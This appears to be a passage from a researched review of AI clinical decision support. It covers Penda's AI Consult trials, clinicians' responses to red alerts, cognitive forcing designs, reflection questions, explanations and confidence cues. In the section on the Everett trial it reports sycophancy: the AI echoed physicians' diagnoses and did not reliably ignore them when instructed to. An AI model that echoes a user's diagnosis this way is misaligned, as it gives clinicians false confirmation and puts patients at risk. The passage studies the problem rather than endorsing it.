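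A clinician who acknowledges a red alert can change the plan or keep it. If the clinician changes it, the model runs again and usually returns yellow or green. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on any part of the visit was red. Penda could calculate the same rate for clinicians without the tool because the model also ran silently on their notes.

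The 2025 study randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult and covered 39,849 visits. At the start, 35–40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so the warnings were making little difference. Penda's managers reviewed the red alerts, found that most were good, and decided that clinicians needed to act on them more often.

From March 2025, respected colleagues at each clinic coached clinicians weekly and showed them cases in which acting on a red alert had improved care. Penda also sent each clinician their own left-in-red rate and told them which tenth of their peers they fell into. Many were surprised by how they compared. Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient left to collect medication. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI Consult group and stayed at about 40% in the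 other group.

Coaching and ranking probably caused part of this drop, but other things changed too. During the first month, the tool was often slow and red alerts did not always appear. Penda fixed the delays before the campaign got going, and by then clinicians had had several weeks to get used to the tool. The study did not randomly assign some clinicians to coaching and others to the tool alone, so it can't separate these effects.

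### Fewer errors in the notes

A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 visits. During the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, before the campaign, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and could have been due to chance. The published figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, a useful but partial improvement.

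Visits also began to go better before any warning appeared. The share of visits in which the model's first response on some part of the visit was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI Consult group and stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, the opposite of the deskilling that researchers feared in Polish colonoscopy centers. Clinicians may have learned to treat patients better, but they may also have learned to avoid red responses by changing what they wrote in the notes, which grew longer during the study.

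Two deaths show what is at stake when clinicians don't act. One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, whose clinician was in the group without the tool. The model ran in the background and produced several red alerts recommending a closer look at the heart and lungs, but the clinician wasn't shown them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, whose clinician did have AI Consult, which recommended oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. This happened early in the first month, and Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts. If they never appeared, telling clinicians to take alerts more seriously would not have helped.

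OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study. Seven of the study's 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. OpenAI also helped analyze the results and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Random assignment and blinded rating make it harder for these interests to distort the main comparison, but independent evidence would still be more convincing.

### The trial that followed patients

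The later randomized trial by Agweyu and colleagues was more independent. The Gates Foundation funded it, and OpenAI had no role in its design or analysis, although OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help to develop AI Consult. Two authors held stock options in Penda. The trial assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. It introduced no new incentives to follow the tool's advice.

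Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if, for example, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency care, or had suffered from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

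As in the SCREEN sepsis trial, the result changes direction with adjustment. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, the raw difference between the groups partly reflects differences between clinics. The adjusted estimate is therefore more informative, but it depends on the statistical model.

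The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. His co-author Alastair Denniston also points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does.

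The outcome measure may also have missed some improvements. In the 2025 study, patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who received only appropriate medication (7.9% vs. 12.3%). Someone who expects an antibiotic and doesn't get one may go to another clinic, even when the first clinician was right not to prescribe it.

The control group may also have performed unusually well. The trial began four days after the 2025 study ended and drew on the same workforce, so some clinicians in the control group had probably used AI Consult recently. Anything they learned from it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

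AI Consult improved clinicians' notes. In an expert review of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan when clinicians had the tool. But the trial found no clear improvement in several decisions it tracked separately, such as whether feverish patients received antibiotics correctly. Clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better writing more than better care.

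### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The experts who rated the trial's 1,000 red alerts also judged whether each clinician's response was justified. The trial's flow diagram makes it possible to combine this with the quality of the advice and what the clinician did:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
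| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 6 | 14 | 11 | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| **All alerts** | **195** | **573** | **232** | **1,000** |
| Clinician's decision judged justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

The panel judged the advice in the top two rows, 92% of the total, to be sound. Clinicians rejected 22% of those alerts (206 of 918) and 40% of the alerts that the panel considered unsafe or inappropriate (17 of 42). They still fully followed about a fifth of each kind, and at least partly followed 25 of the 42 bad recommendations. Giving clinicians complete freedom to disagree did not reliably protect patients from the model's mistakes.

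These figures are fairly strong evidence for pressuring clinicians to act on alerts. If clinicians had acted on every alert they rejected, they would have followed 206 more sound recommendations and 17 more bad ones. That would help patients overall unless a bad recommendation did at least 12 times as much harm as a sound one did good. In the earlier model, complying also beats reflecting when 92% of alerts are right, even if a false alert does as much harm as a true one does good.

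However, the comparison probably makes compliance look better than it is, because advice can be safe and appropriate without making much difference. A reminder to record a missing temperature is sound, but most patients will do equally well without it. The panel rated the quality of the advice, but nobody measured how much patients benefited when clinicians followed it. If the average benefit was small, a few serious mistakes could cancel it out.

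The panel considered only 284 of the 1,000 decisions justified, but this total may make the clinicians' judgment look worse than it was. Most of the decisions the panel faulted were partial responses. It considered 487 of the 573 partial responses unjustified, and the advice was sound in at least 446 of those 487. A clinician who followed part of the advice could have been right on one point and wrong on another, and still received a single unfavorable verdict.

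The panel's verdicts also match the quality of the advice suspiciously closely. The panel judged 180 of the decisions to follow an alert fully to be justified, and 180 of the fully followed alerts contained sound advice. It judged 18 rejections to be justified, and clinicians had rejected 17 alerts with unsafe or inappropriate advice. These may not be the same cases, but the panel seems to have mostly judged whether the clinician did what good advice would recommend. If so, the 28.4% figure adds little to the fact that clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts.

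### What the notes leave out

When a clinician's reason for rejecting an alert isn't in the notes, a justified rejection looks like carelessness to someone reading them. The patient may have refused a test or been unable to pay for it, or the pharmacy may have run out of the recommended drug. In the 2025 survey, clinicians asked for advice that took account of which medicines were available locally. One, who had good reason to leave a visit in red, complained of getting the red for prescribing an injection even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

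The reviewers also had to read the model's advice to judge the response to it. The pathology experiment showed that even a poor suggestion can sway experts. Reviewers who see a plausible recommendation first may find the clinician's different plan harder to defend than if they had read only the notes.

The 2025 study allows a rough comparison because its physicians rated the care without seeing the model's response. The table shows how often they found an error in each part of the visit, grouped by the color of the model's last response on that part. It includes visits in which the model ran silently.

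| Model's last response | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The physicians found no significant treatment error in about 32% of the visits that ended with a red for treatment, and no significant diagnostic error in 54% of those that ended with a red for diagnosis. The trial's panel, which had read the advice, judged only 8% of the decisions not to follow it to be justified. The two groups answered different questions about different visits, so the gap doesn't measure how much the advice influenced the panel. But it is a reason to doubt that more than 90% of the rejections were mistakes.

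Physicians often disagree about such cases. When two physicians rated the same visit in the 2025 study, they agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than chance would predict. One physician's judgment of a clinician's decision is therefore weak evidence, though averages over thousands of visits can still show a difference between groups.

### When following becomes the target

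Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a visit may end in red because the clinician did not see the alert, did not read it, or read it and decided against it. Penda wanted to know about all of these cases, but its ranking counted them the same way, so a clinician who examined the patient and correctly rejected the advice dropped as far as one who closed the alert without reading it.

This creates a risk that economists call Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have an incentive to improve it. Clinicians could lower their left-in-red rate by giving better care, but also by following advice they doubted or by adding a sentence to the notes that cleared the red. For diagnosis and treatment, turning a red into a green would tend to go with fewer errors, judging by the table above. For tests, the color had no clear relationship with errors, so pressing clinicians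 to clear those reds might not have helped patients.

There is some evidence that the notes improved more by a model's standards than by a doctor's. Korom and colleagues also had two other OpenAI models rate the visits. Treatment errors fell by 19% and 22% in the models' ratings, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings, and Korom and colleagues suggest Goodhart's law as a possible explanation. But the models may just have been more consistent. Physicians who disagree about what counts as an error add noise to the ratings, which makes a real difference look smaller.

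By the end of the campaign, the tenth of clinicians with the lowest rates left no visits in red, down from about 20% at the start. In the later trial, roughly 4% of red alerts were unsafe or inappropriate. If the same was true here, a clinician who rejected only those alerts would still leave about 4% of reds unresolved, unless the model withdrew the alert after the clinician wrote a fuller note. A rate of zero could therefore mean that a clinician had explained every disagreement well, or had stopped disagreeing. Among the clinicians with the highest rates, the rates rose again toward the end, so the ranking may have had the least effect on those who most needed to pay attention.

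The ranking also did not count yellow alerts, which clinicians could leave unopened. Vyonne Njeri, a clinician at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and suggested checking his heart. She heard a murmur through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. Njeri finds the advice helpful only about half the time.

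## Making clinicians commit or answer questions before they decide

Penda's coaching put pressure on clinicians to act on advice. A hospital can also put pressure on them to think about it, by changing what the software shows and when. This is cognitive forcing, and the idea is older than AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to safety-critical work such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people before they act. Decision support can build in a similar interruption in several ways:

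| Design | Sequence for the clinician |
|---|---|
| Commit first | Study the case, record a judgment, see the advice, then keep or change the judgment |
| Wait | Study the case while the software withholds the advice for a set time, see the advice, then decide |
| Ask for advice | Study the case, request the advice if it seems useful, then decide |
| Answer questions | See the advice, choose a plan, answer a question that challenges it, then confirm or change the plan |

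Delaying the advice should keep it from becoming the doctor's starting hypothesis. A question asked after the advice can't prevent this, but it can point to evidence the doctor skipped.

### Withholding the advice at first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared the three delaying designs with simpler interfaces that showed an AI's prediction and an explanation straight away. Their participants were members of the public, not clinicians, and made choices about nutrition. The cognitive forcing designs made people less likely to rely on the AI when it was wrong, but they still followed some wrong predictions when they would have decided better without AI.

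Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) recount in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* that participants reported a higher mental load with the designs that helped them, and often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

The benefit was also uneven. Participants with a high "need for cognition," psychologists' term for the motivation to do effortful thinking, gained the most. If clinicians respond the same way, those least inclined to check advice would improve the least. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later study that points in that direction. In that study of 373 participants, three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

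A doctor can spend a fixed wait answering a pager instead of thinking about the case. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes an alternative outside medicine, in which the AI becomes available once the user has visibly worked on the task. The paper compares this with a delay of similar length that ends regardless of what the user does, which should separate the benefit of engagement from that of a pause.

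Miller (2023) objects more fundamentally, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, that although cognitive forcing delays the recommendation, the software still explains only that recommendation and not the other options. Miller would prefer software that presents evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the user. Fischer and colleagues cite a test of this approach in which physicians valued the chance to reflect and felt more confident in their decisions, but their diagnoses were barely more accurate.

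A Chinese system for complex lung cancer lists several possible treatments and what a doctor needs to find out before choosing each one. This is close to what Miller wants, although the system also ranks the treatments. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 physicians wrote 2,250 treatment strategies for written cases. The strategies averaged 66 out of 100 with the system, 61 with reference material from the same knowledge base and 53 without help. The scores measured how many of an expert panel's requirements each strategy met, so the gain is in the completeness of written plans. The study wasn't designed to show whether physicians became better at rejecting bad advice.

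### Physicians who answer first

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians committed to an unaided answer to each of 16 multiple-choice questions before seeing the answer and cited sources from an AI called CORA. They then had to rate whether each source supported CORA's answer before keeping or changing their own. The platform wouldn't continue without a response.

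The physicians became more accurate but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have, even though they had recorded an answer and checked the sources. Every physician followed the same sequence, so the study can't show whether false reliance would have been worse if the AI's answer had been on the screen from the start. The source check may also have been weaker than it looks, because physicians already knew which answer each source was meant to support.

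### Whether the AI or the clinician goes first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. In both groups, after the physician and the AI had each given an analysis, the AI could summarize where the two agreed and disagreed and critique each diagnosis.

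| Measure | AI first | Clinician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| AI's diagnoses included all three of the clinician's initial ones | 3% | 48% |
| Complete overlap in next steps | 24% | 52% |

Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. This baseline comes from the clinician-first group's answers before consulting the AI, so some of that group's later gain could come from looking at the case a second time. The AI alone averaged 87%, not significantly different from the scores of physicians who used it.

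The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points or more. However, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

This doesn't mean that seeing advice first improves judgment. The AI scored well above the unaided physicians, so moving toward its answers would usually raise a physician's score, whether or not the physician had thought about them. The researchers also used the AI's ordinary output without planting errors, so the trial provides little evidence about which order protects patients when the advice is wrong.

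The clinician-first group better shows how advice changed individual decisions, because its physicians recorded an answer before and after seeing the AI's advice. Their combined score for the final diagnosis and next steps, out of four points, rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12, by a total of 13. Committing to an answer clearly didn't make physicians too stubborn to learn from the AI, but in about 8% of cases their final answer scored lower than their first.

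The trial can't show whether physicians in the AI-first group gave up correct ideas of their own, because they never recorded an answer without the AI. Everett and colleagues suspect that the AI was more persuasive when its analysis came first, which fits the results of the skin study described earlier.

### When the AI follows the clinician

The trial did measure a shift in the AI's answers toward the physicians' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI was far more likely to list all of a physician's diagnoses if it was given them first. Everett and colleagues connect this with sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with their users. Developers train these models partly on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

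This weakens the main argument for committing first, which is that the patient gets two independent opinions. If a physician enters a wrong diagnosis, the AI may repeat it with supporting reasons, and the physician may take that as confirmation. The AI might have listed different diagnoses if the physician hadn't entered one.

The problem seems fixable, though. Physicians in the trial pasted the case and their own answers into the same conversation, and the model didn't always disregard those answers when instructed to. Software could instead store the clinician's answer separately, send the model only the case, and show the clinician a comparison only after both answers are recorded.

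The comparison may matter more than the order. In an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring, physicians who used an ordinary LLM did not do significantly better than those without one. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement in their trial to their custom design, which lays out disagreements for the physician to consider. That is plausible, but physicians were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, and the later group had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% were using it for the first time, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

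Without waiting for such evidence, a Duke University team advises radiologists to read brain scans carefully first and use AI as a second opinion. Doraiswamy and Benioff describe in TIME how the team tested an AI that marks swelling and tiny bleeds on brain scans of Alzheimer's patients. The AI helped expert radiologists find these signs but also mistook harmless blurs for something dangerous.

### Software that asks questions

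A "reflection machine" is used later, once the doctor has seen the advice and has a plan. *Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes it as a second program that runs alongside the decision support and makes no recommendations. The paper describes it as thinking "against" the doctor, whereas decision support thinks "for" the doctor. It takes in the patient's data, the recommendation and the doctor's plan, and responds with a question.

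The question could be about the weakest evidence for the plan, the strongest evidence for an alternative, or a test nobody has done that might change the recommendation. Haselager and colleagues illustrate the need for such questions with the case of a 40-year-old man who had had back pain for over a year. Decision support at a Dutch clinic estimated his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, and the surgeon sent him to a physical and psychological treatment program instead. His pain persisted, and a physiotherapist in the program suspected spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirmed it, and three months after surgery his symptoms were gone.

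There had been clues, since the pain spread to both legs after 500 meters of walking and went away with rest, and he tended to lean forward. But a reflection machine could have drawn attention to them only if they were in its data. The clinic's software uses patient questionnaires, and Haselager and colleagues acknowledge that many factors in back pain are hard to quantify. The machine might still have displayed a question about the missing scan. It would also have displayed one for many patients whose surgeons were right, and some of those patients might then have had tests or operations they didn't need.

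Members of the same group had built a simple prototype in 2022. In one of its cases, a patient's cough could come from lung cancer, a respiratory infection, acid reflux or a blood pressure drug. The user read the case, saw a suggested diagnosis and picked one of the four. The program then displayed one question, which could be as basic as "Are you sure?" If the program had low confidence in the user's choice, the question was whether the user had considered a particular finding that didn't fit that diagnosis. The user could then change the diagnosis.

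The prototype showed that a program needs very little medical knowledge to produce reasonable questions. It couldn't show that the questions improved diagnoses, because the cases had no correct answer and the suggested diagnosis was arbitrary.

### Ten questions about a back-pain patient

Fischer and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy lists ten types of questions to ask clinicians. It combines Socratic questions from teaching with a list of questions that people commonly ask about AI systems. The examples here, for a patient considering back surgery, are adapted from sample questions in the taxonomy's preprint and a later prototype.

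| Subject of the question | Example |
|---|---|
| Case information | When did the patient have the earlier operation, and on which part of the spine? |
| Relevance of the data | Could the leg pain come from a different condition? |
| Dataset | Does the model leave out something that affects the result, such as body weight? |
| Causal structure | Which findings support surgery, and which contradict it? |
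| Alternatives | Have similar patients received a different treatment? |
| The doctor's assumptions | Did the prediction change your first judgment, and if so, why? |
| Patient's preferences | Would anything prevent the patient from spending several weeks recovering? |
| Consequences | Could surgery have unintended effects? |
| Possible changes | Could something change first that would make surgery more likely to work? |
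| Model behavior | Would you suggest the same treatment if the patient were five years older? |

An orthopedic surgeon and a researcher reviewed the question types and found none missing, but said that questions should "help and not irritate." Fischer and colleagues left testing whether the questions improve decisions to later work. Their argument for using the questions is based mostly on education research and on studies of reflection in which doctors had no AI advice.

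Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, then added five questions to a copy of the back-pain software and showed it to six spine clinicians. The clinicians generally thought the questions wouldn't help them much, because they already considered earlier operations routinely and thought the patient's age was less important. But they said questions could remind a tired clinician to check something at the end of the day, and could help a novice see where the software falls short. For example, an earlier operation may considerably lower the software's prediction for surgery even if it took place 20 years ago and no longer matters.

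The interviews recorded opinions about the questions but didn't test whether the questions improved anyone's decisions. Experienced clinicians could also be wrong about what they need. A doctor who routinely asks about earlier operations may still forget to when busy, and few people can say how often they forget.

Questions can mislead as well. One question in the prototype was whether a patient's expectation of recovery could be changed from "no" to "yes," with a note that this would raise the expected effectiveness of surgery from 23% to 46%. The prediction changes by that much when someone edits the input, but making a patient more optimistic may not double the chance of success, because pessimistic patients may have good reasons to expect a poor result.

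In the taxonomy, Fischer and colleagues had advised against using LLMs to write the questions, because the results could be irrelevant or unreliable. In 2026 they tried it anyway, hoping to cover more situations than a fixed list can. They used a standard technique to estimate how much each fact about the patient contributed to the prediction, and an LLM to turn those estimates into questions, such as why the doctor would choose a treatment despite the factors against it. A few of the questions mentioned things that weren't in the patient data, such as hemoglobin levels.

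### Time, irritation and answers by rote

In the Everett trial, physicians who committed first took about a minute longer per case, or 92 seconds longer once the researchers excluded six who hadn't followed the instructions. At 92 seconds each, 20 patients a day would add roughly half an hour, and the 50 daily alerts in the earlier example would add well over an hour. A one-line judgment would be quicker than the full written analysis used in the trial, but it would demand less thought.

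Clinicians who have to answer questions may also stop thinking about their answers, as may have happened with the terse override reasons described earlier. The 2022 prototype's designers also expected people to get used to repeated questions. They suggested asking only when a doctor seems to have accepted or rejected advice without much thought, or has overlooked something important. Asking about every decision can cause alert fatigue. If the advice is right 95% of the time, 19 of every 20 questions put to a doctor who follows it will challenge a good plan.

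Prompting only the clinicians who need it would reduce the burden, but the software would have to assess their competence. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) warns that this could reduce professionals' control over their own development. Frequent prompts may hold back experienced clinicians, but those still learning may need them. Any prompt can also imply that the clinician wasn't thinking.

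### Good advice that clinicians talk themselves out of

Committing first can also make clinicians reject advice they should have taken. In an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who had to record a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether or not the AI was right. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on how often the AI is right when the two disagree. Suppose there are 100 disagreements, and in each one either the doctor or the AI is right. If the advice comes first, the doctor accepts 80% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If the doctor commits first, the figures fall to 65% and 20%. With these invented numbers, the doctor's final answer is correct this often:

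| Disagreements in which the AI is right | Advice first | Doctor commits first |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 76 | 68 |
| 57 of 100 | 71 | 71 |
| 40 of 100 | 68 | 74 |

When an AI usually outperforms the doctor, as in the Everett trial, there is reason to show its advice first. Most sepsis alerts are false, which is a case for having doctors commit before seeing them. But doctors can commit first only on a patient they are already considering, and much of a sepsis alert's value lies in drawing attention to a patient nobody was worried about. The alert can't do that if the software withholds it until the doctor has formed an opinion.

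### Measuring reflection

These comparisons measure accuracy, which Fischer and colleagues argue is too narrow a test on its own. They propose also asking clinicians whether a tool helped them consider alternatives and understand the options, using a questionnaire with items such as whether the system "helped me to compare and contrast different options." They haven't yet validated the questionnaire. A doctor who understands the options can explain them to the patient, which is valuable even when the decision stays the same.

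But the earlier study of medical students suggests that self-reports don't reliably show whether reflection protected the patient. The physicians whose tool showed evidence for and against each option would probably have rated it highly on such a questionnaire, even though it barely improved their diagnoses.

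## Showing clinicians how far to trust each recommendation

If software prompts doctors to reconsider every decision, most of the plans they recheck will be good ones. Checking would take less time if doctors knew in advance which recommendations to doubt. Developers have tried explaining the recommendations, rating their reliability, or hiding them when the model's confidence is low.

### Heatmaps and a biased model

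An explanation could reveal that a model reached its answer for a bad reason. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 JAMA study that tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They diagnosed the cause of patients' respiratory failure, and an AI rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, colored overlays marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the rating.

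Clinicians were right about 73% of the time on their own. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The researchers also showed clinicians models they had deliberately trained to be biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with these models, and the heatmaps didn't help, even though they highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs.

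A heatmap shows which parts of an image the model used but not what it inferred from them. A clinician who sees a highlighted collarbone has to work out that the model is using it to estimate the patient's age, and could easily mistake the highlighting for a display artifact.

Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase could have been due to chance.

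### Explanations in words

An LLM can explain its diagnosis in sentences, which should be easier to check than colors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases. The ranges in the table depend on both whether the model's diagnosis was right and whether its explanation was right.

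| Advice | Gain in accuracy over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the model's errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw hardly any explanation. Much of the gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned in steps, compared with 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis when it gave a list.

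Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage when the researchers adjusted for whether the model was right, but it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases that the model got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Each format produced only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so the study can't show precisely how explanations affect the response to errors.

The list of five did worst, perhaps because it looked complete and radiologists stopped considering anything that wasn't on it. This is a reason for caution about designs like the one Miller favors, which present evidence for several options, although this list differed by also ranking them.

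### An AI that shows its work

Some newer systems, called agentic AI, use tools to search guidelines, run calculators and examine images while they work on an answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 24-year-old woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without these tools, OpenAI's o3 model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With them, it looked up whether adenosine is safe in asthma, found that the drug can dangerously narrow the airways, and recommended verapamil instead. Doctors who can see the search can check the guideline themselves.

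Three physicians evaluated o3's work on 315 cases, mostly from medical exams and textbooks. They compared its reasoning with and without tools. They also ranked three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them: o3's with tools, o3's without tools, and one from the older GPT-4o. The study defines two kinds of misplaced trust:

- Over-reliance is the share of a model's wrong answers that physicians ranked first. For o3 with tools, this was 49 of about 205, or 23.9%.
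- Wrongful distrust, which the study calls AI aversion, is the share of a model's right answers that physicians did not rank first. For o3 with tools, this was 5 of about 110, or 4.6%.

Without tools, o3's rates were 27.4% and 52.9%. But neither measure shows what a doctor would do with a patient. The physicians had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong, and ranking at random would put about a third of wrong answers in first place. Physicians could also rank a right answer below another right answer without distrusting it.

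Physicians' first choice was also often wrong, which the low rate of wrongful distrust does not show. They ranked o3 with tools first in 154 cases, and its answer was wrong in 49 of those, or 32%. They preferred its reasoning in 265 cases, although they could have rejected both explanations if neither was good. The answer was right in only about 110 of those cases, so at least 155 of the preferred explanations led to a wrong answer. The most common reason for trusting the reasoning was that it cited guidelines or other literature.

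Yan and colleagues chose o3, a 2025 model, because newer models such as GPT-5 hid many of these steps from users. If the software doesn't display its guideline search, a clinician can't inspect it.

### A traffic light for the advice

A rating takes less time to read than an explanation. Qazi and colleagues tested a rating in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), which followed their earlier trial of planted errors. The 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

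One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The traffic lights rated the AI's own advice, unlike AI Consult's colors, which flag problems in a clinician's notes.

According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the three ratings to set the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it is between that figure and 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's test accuracy were 80%, ratings of 90%, 85% and 50% would average 75% and turn the light red.

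Physicians with the two cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers who didn't know each physician's group graded the answers. The score covers all six cases, so if the cues helped only in the three cases with planted errors, the gain on those would be about 15 points. Because physicians saw both cues together, the trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the test accuracy.

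The light may also work less well on an LLM's own mistakes. GPT-5.1 helped to rate advice from ChatGPT-5.1. It could plausibly detect an error that a researcher had inserted, but it might well rate its own error as correct. The other two models provide some protection, but they were trained on much of the same kind of text and may make some of the same mistakes.

### The AI's record on similar cases

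A hospital could instead show how often the AI was right about earlier patients similar to the current one. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) recommends this for physicians, based on an experiment with 272 participants. It reports that showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases improved participants' decisions, while stating its overall accuracy didn't.

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes the original experiment, in which the participants were US adults from an online research platform, not physicians. They saw details such as a person's age, education and working hours, guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year, and learned after each guess whether it was right. Most had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time.

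The researchers calculated the AI's accuracy on similar cases by training a second model to predict the AI's errors. This model sorted people into groups with similar characteristics. Participants saw how often the AI had been right for the relevant group, such as 82.5% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| AI's answer and its overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
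| AI's answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| AI's answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. An ordinary confidence score worked at least as well as the record on similar cases. Stating the overall accuracy made people more likely to follow the AI, but the figure was the same every time, so it couldn't help them choose when to do so. These results make it more likely that the traffic light, rather than the test accuracy, helped the physicians in Qazi's trial, although guessing incomes is a very different task.

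In medicine, there may be few similar patients from which to judge an AI's reliability. If the AI has handled only four and was right about all of them, its 100% record means little. Cabitza (2026), in *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI*, proposes a second estimate that combines sparse results like these with prior expectations. For example, if the AI is right 80% of the time overall and the calculation gives that figure the weight of ten patients, the estimate becomes 12 out of 14, or 86%.

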